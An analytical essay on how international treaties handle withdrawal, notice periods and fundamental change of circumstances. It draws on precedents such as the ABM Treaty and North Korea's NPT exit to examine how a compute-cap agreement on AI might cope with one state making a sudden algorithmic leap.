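Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty does not mention withdrawal, Article 56 allows it only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The withdrawing party must then give at least 12 months' notice.

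Helfer (2012) explains in *Terminating Treaties* that the lawyers who drafted Article 56 disagreed about which treaties should allow withdrawal. One of them, Humphrey Waldock, thought states could leave alliances and agreements on technical cooperation but that disarmament treaties should continue indefinitely. The final text did not adopt Waldock's lists. If those lists are still a guide, a state could more easily leave a treaty on joint model testing than one that capped compute, if neither treaty had an exit clause.

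Article 62 is the rule a party would most likely invoke after a leap. It allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, on three further conditions:

- The parties did not foresee the change.
- The original circumstances were "an essential basis of the consent of the parties".
- The change radically transforms the obligations that the parties still have to perform.

Customary law lets states leave a treaty over a fundamental change of circumstances, but only in exceptional cases, according to the Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*. A party cannot rely on a change that it caused by breaking the treaty.

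An AI breakthrough would probably fail the first condition, that the change was unforeseen. Researchers expect methods to improve, sometimes suddenly, and a treaty with adjustable thresholds would show that its negotiators expected this too. A party that had fallen behind could reply that nobody foresaw the size or date of the breakthrough, even if everyone expected progress. The International Court of Justice heard a similar argument in 1997, when Hungary tried to escape a 1977 treaty on building dams in the Danube. Hungary cited political upheaval, the project's falling economic value and new environmental knowledge. The court held that these changes were not completely unforeseen and that the treaty gave the parties ways to adjust.

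The condition about obligations is just as hard to meet, because the change has to make the obligation essentially different from the one the state accepted. In the hypothetical case of two states with a compute cap, the discovery makes the cap less useful but no harder to obey. Iceland made a similar argument in a fisheries dispute in the 1970s, citing new fishing techniques among other changes, and the International Court of Justice rejected it.

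The parties could make Article 62 easier to invoke by stating in the treaty that a rough balance of capability was an essential basis of their consent. That would help a party left behind by a leap, but it would also give every party an argument for leaving whenever the balance shifted. Finke suggests that Article 62 might apply if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. This is doubtful too, because people who write about AI treaties already foresee that possibility.

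The law on amendments favours the leader. A treaty's parties can change it by agreement, but under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment does not normally bind a party that refuses to join it. If the others wanted a lower cap after a leap, the leader could refuse and keep complying with the old one.

### Why states agree for a few years at a time

States often deal with an uncertain future by limiting how long an agreement lasts. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) argues that they set time limits more often when they face more uncertainty or dislike risk more, and less often when such limits are burdensome. Tests on a random sample of agreements supported this.

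The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota to raise and steady the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries, whose production was growing fast, wanted room to expand. They could agree because the quotas would last only a few years. Later agreements changed the shares, and by 1983 Brazil's had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that the short term made the promises credible, since every member had reason to keep them until the next negotiation.

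A country that became a stronger coffee producer asked for a larger quota, and the others could grant it without endangering anyone. After a leap in AI methods, however, safety may require a smaller compute allowance, while the leader will want a larger one. Planned renegotiation gives the parties an occasion to talk, but the leader may have the most bargaining power when the agreement most needs tightening.

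Meyer's *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) argues that before signing an agreement, a state that expects to grow stronger often demands either easier exit or a larger share of the benefits. If the United States and China each expected to make the next big discovery, both would want a way out, so they might quickly agree on an exit clause.

### The case against easy exit

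Some doubt that flexible agreements are serious ones. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko found that treaties last longer than executive agreements, which a US president can make without submitting them to the Senate as treaties, and took this as a sign of stronger commitment. Koremenos objects that Nyarko did not account for how long the parties meant each agreement to last. A permanent treaty may also last because it demands very little.

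A better argument against easy exit is Helfer's point that states invest less in complying with a treaty if they think their partners may leave. A follower that expected the leader to quit an AI agreement would probably keep spare chips and a research team ready, and the leader could mistake these for preparations to cheat. Easy exit also makes threats to leave more believable, so a party can use them to extract concessions.

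Helfer also gives the case for exit clauses. They work like insurance, making more states willing to join and to accept demanding obligations. A state that can leave lawfully also has less reason to stay and cheat in secret. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found withdrawal clauses in 70 percent of a sample of 234 agreements. Yet states rarely leave. Helfer found that states had left only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral agreements registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004.

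An exit clause probably does little to weaken a limit agreed between two great powers, because nobody could force either of them to stay. The clause gives each power permission to leave, which it hardly needs, and in exchange the other gets advance warning.

### How much notice to require

A notice period is the time between a state's announcement that it is leaving and the end of its obligations. The state must comply until the period ends, and it remains responsible for earlier breaches after it leaves. The standard work on notice periods is *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010). *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) draws on Koremenos and Nau's argument that relatively long notice discourages sudden, opportunistic exits.

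States appear to choose notice periods with some care. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) notes that more than half of the notice periods in a study by Koremenos differ from the Vienna Convention's default of 12 months. Koremenos found longer notice periods in treaties where enforcement is a problem, according to *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019). Treaties with a commitment problem tend to have longer waiting periods, during which no party may give notice. A compute cap between rivals would have both problems, so by this pattern it should have longer notice and waiting periods.

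Long notice periods have a limit, however, because a leader can ignore them. Suppose the leader would lose 20 units in sanctions, trade and reputation by openly breaking an agreement, but would lose only what it gives up while waiting if it left lawfully.

| Leader's gain per month outside | Cost of waiting 4 months | Cost of waiting 12 months | Cost of waiting 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 30 |
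| 2 | 8 | 24 | 60 |
| 6 | 24 | 72 | 180 |

The leader does better by breaking the agreement whenever it would lose more than 20 by waiting. If leaving would gain it 1 a month, it would respect a year's notice but would not wait out the second half of a five-year term. If a leap raised that gain to 6 a month, it would not respect even four months' notice. These invented figures leave out the time that long notice gives the other parties to prepare, which reduces what the leader gains by leaving.

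### The United States leaves the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. It had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had "jeopardized its supreme interests". Each party judged this for itself, though it had to tell the other what the events were.

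By the late 1990s, American politicians were more worried about missiles from North Korea or Iran than about a Russian attack. President Bill Clinton's administration tried to amend the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to allow a limited national defence, but Russia refused. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001. The United States cited extraordinary events, namely the efforts of other states and groups to obtain missiles and weapons of mass destruction, not anything Russia had done. In public, Bush said the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" (quoted in Finke).

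President Vladimir Putin called the US decision to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Russia had enough missiles to overwhelm any defence the United States was likely to build soon. Putin also wanted to keep negotiating on offensive weapons. On 24 May 2002, three weeks before the withdrawal took effect, he and President George W. Bush signed the Moscow Treaty, which required each country to cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012.

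The new treaty required little of the United States. Bush had already planned cuts of that size and would have been content without a written agreement. The treaty had no inspections of its own and did not require either side to destroy the warheads it removed. Its limit applied only on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. Either side could leave on three months' notice without naming any extraordinary event.

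The harmful effects of the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty came later. On 14 June 2002, the day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that had never come into force. START II would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, the technology that had made SALT I much less useful. In 2018, Putin presented several new nuclear weapons and described them as a response to the withdrawal.

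The US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 is probably the best precedent for a leader lawfully leaving an AI agreement. The United States gave the required six months' notice, and cooperation with Russia continued on terms that restrained the United States less. Russia could stay calm because its missiles still deterred an attack. A follower that feared falling permanently behind in AI might not wait out a six-month notice period.

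A powerful state can also leave a treaty to replace it. Helfer describes how the United States and the European Communities withdrew from the old global trade agreement in the mid-1990s and joined the new World Trade Organization. Developing countries then had to accept the new obligations as a package. An AI leader could similarly leave an agreement that caps compute and offer access to its models only to countries that signed a replacement.

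### North Korea and the missing day

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In early 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, suspected that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared, and asked to visit two sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave. The treaty requires three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" behind the decision. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it after talks with the United States.

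North Korea revived its suspended notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003, after the 1994 deal on reactors and fuel oil had collapsed. It argued that it had used up all but one day of the notice period ten years earlier, so its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It cited American hostility and a critical resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency as its reasons.

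Other governments objected that the treaty does not mention suspending a notice of withdrawal. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, but the state would then presumably have to start the notice period again, which would have kept North Korea in the treaty until April. Many governments also doubted that North Korea's complaints were the kind of extraordinary events the treaty meant. In 1993 the United States, Britain and Russia, which administer the treaty, had publicly questioned North Korea's reasons for leaving. Some governments argued that a country already breaking its inspection duties should not be able to escape them by leaving.

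Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty never settled whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. At a meeting in the spring of 2003, the chair held North Korea's nameplate so that members would not have to decide whether to display it. Finke notes that many members still do not recognise the withdrawal and that the United States considers North Korea in violation of the treaty. This ambiguity kept legal pressure on North Korea but did not stop it from testing a nuclear bomb in 2006.

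An AI treaty could require a state that suspends its withdrawal notice to start the notice period again, which would avoid disputes over how much of it remains. Keeping inspectors in place is more important. North Korea expelled them in December 2002, before it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Helfer notes that many investment treaties protect existing investors for ten to twenty years after the treaties end. An AI treaty could similarly keep monitoring chips that a state acquired as a member for some years after it left. A leading AI state that left might well switch the monitors off, but that would at least be a clear breach.

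### Finke's five-year agreement

Finke proposes an agreement in which China and the members of NATO would limit, for five years, the compute that anyone may use to train a model. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit. These would have to address AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. The parties would vote on the conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

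Finke reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none listed conditions under which it would end because it had succeeded. The closest model is the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, which committed states mainly to research before the Montreal Protocol added binding limits. Finke would impose binding limits from the start, because AI advances too quickly for research to come first.

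The limit is most vulnerable at the end of its five years. Extending it requires agreement, so a leader that wanted to be free of it could reject every proposal and wait for it to expire. Finke also warns that developers who expect the limit to lapse could spend the final years preparing for that. A stronger default would keep the limit in force until the parties agreed on something else, but governments would be more reluctant to sign.

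Any party could also leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, on four months' notice. Finke derives this figure from a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction time for a very large centre is 12 months, but Finke uses the four-month record for a frontier centre. A member that gives notice when construction starts will be free of the agreement by the time the outsider can begin training.

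This depends on spotting the construction early. If spies find the site two months late, the outsider can train for two months before the member is free of the agreement. A four-month notice period is also short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state could realistically catch up.

When the United States, Britain and France signed a new naval treaty in 1936, they kept the 35,000-ton limit on battleships but allowed themselves to exceed it if a country outside the treaty did. Japan had refused to join and would not reveal what it was building. In 1938 the three countries raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Such a clause lets the parties respond to an outsider without leaving the treaty, although each use weakens the limit.

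Neither solution works for a leap made by software alone, because no one has to build anything and so there is no construction period to match. Suppose the follower in the invented case learns of the leader's discovery after three months and gives four months' notice. The agreement stops binding it in month seven, when the leader's real lead has grown from seven months to 14.

Even then, the follower lacks the method. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the follower would need four times as many chips to match a doubling of the leader's speed. If the agreement stopped it from building during the notice period, it would finish construction in month 11 at the earliest, when the gap would be 18 months. A shorter notice period would free both the follower and the leader sooner.

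### Clauses written for a leap

The parties could instead agree in advance on what happens after a leap. Four clauses for this seem worth considering, and some have more support in existing treaties and proposals than others.

| Clause | Basis | What obeying would cost the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report a leap | An inference from proposals for reporting AI incidents | Surprise, and perhaps the secret itself |
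| Emergency meeting | The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty | Very little |
| Temporary freeze | An inference, with no direct precedent used here | Part of its lead, if only the leader has to stop |
| Automatic revision of thresholds | An extension of the adjustable limits in Scher and colleagues and the Montreal Protocol | Most of the military or commercial benefit |

A duty to report needs a trigger that both sides can measure. The parties might, for example, have to report any model that reached a given test score with less than half the compute they had expected. The leader would be more willing to report the result than the method, but rivals would learn even from the result that a better method existed. The leader would probably report only if it expected to be found out anyway or was worried about its own system.

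The party in the lead would almost certainly attend an emergency meeting, since it could refuse every proposal there. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, a country could call a conference if it believed changed circumstances had materially affected its naval security. The treaty also provided for a conference after eight years to consider technical developments. But any changes needed every party's agreement, and a party that did not get what it wanted could still leave, as Japan did.

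An even closer parallel to an AI leap is a statement attached to the ABM Treaty, in which the parties agreed to discuss limits on any future missile defences based on new physical principles. In 1985, when President Ronald Reagan wanted to develop lasers and other weapons in space, his administration claimed that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test such systems. Many senators and several of the original negotiators disagreed, and the Clinton administration returned to the stricter reading in 1993. The promise to discuss future technologies had given the United States, the technological leader, room to reinterpret the treaty once it wanted to develop them.

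A temporary freeze would give the parties time to negotiate before the gap widened. If only the leader stopped, a two-month freeze would cut a seven-month lead to about five, so the leader would have a strong reason to refuse or to hide its discovery. A freeze on both sides would preserve the lead and be easier to accept. Inspectors would find it much harder to verify a halt in research than a halt in training.

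Automatic revision looks like the strongest of these clauses. Under the Montreal Protocol, a large enough majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds every party, including those that voted against it. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty also has adjustable thresholds, but an AI treaty could go further and set its compute cap by formula, so that the cap would halve if a new method needed half as much compute.

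The formula has a serious flaw if only one side has the method. Suppose the leader makes its training 7.2 times as efficient, so the common cap falls from 10^24 operations to 1.4 × 10^23. The leader can still train models as capable as before, but the follower, using the old method, loses about 86 percent of its permitted training compute. A follower would be foolish to accept such a clause unless the leader had to share the method.

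The agreement could set a separate cap for each side, which would fall only when that side's methods improved. The follower would then lose nothing, and the leader would gain little from its discovery except cheaper training. But the leader would have a strong reason to hide the discovery, so this clause would depend on the duty to report and on independent tests of new models.

A party that pulls ahead is more likely to comply if refusing brings an immediate penalty. An agreement could require chip deliveries to stop, or stricter limits to take effect, when a party conceals a leap or misses the emergency meeting. Stricter limits would be most effective if they were built into the chips, as Aarne and Petrie propose.
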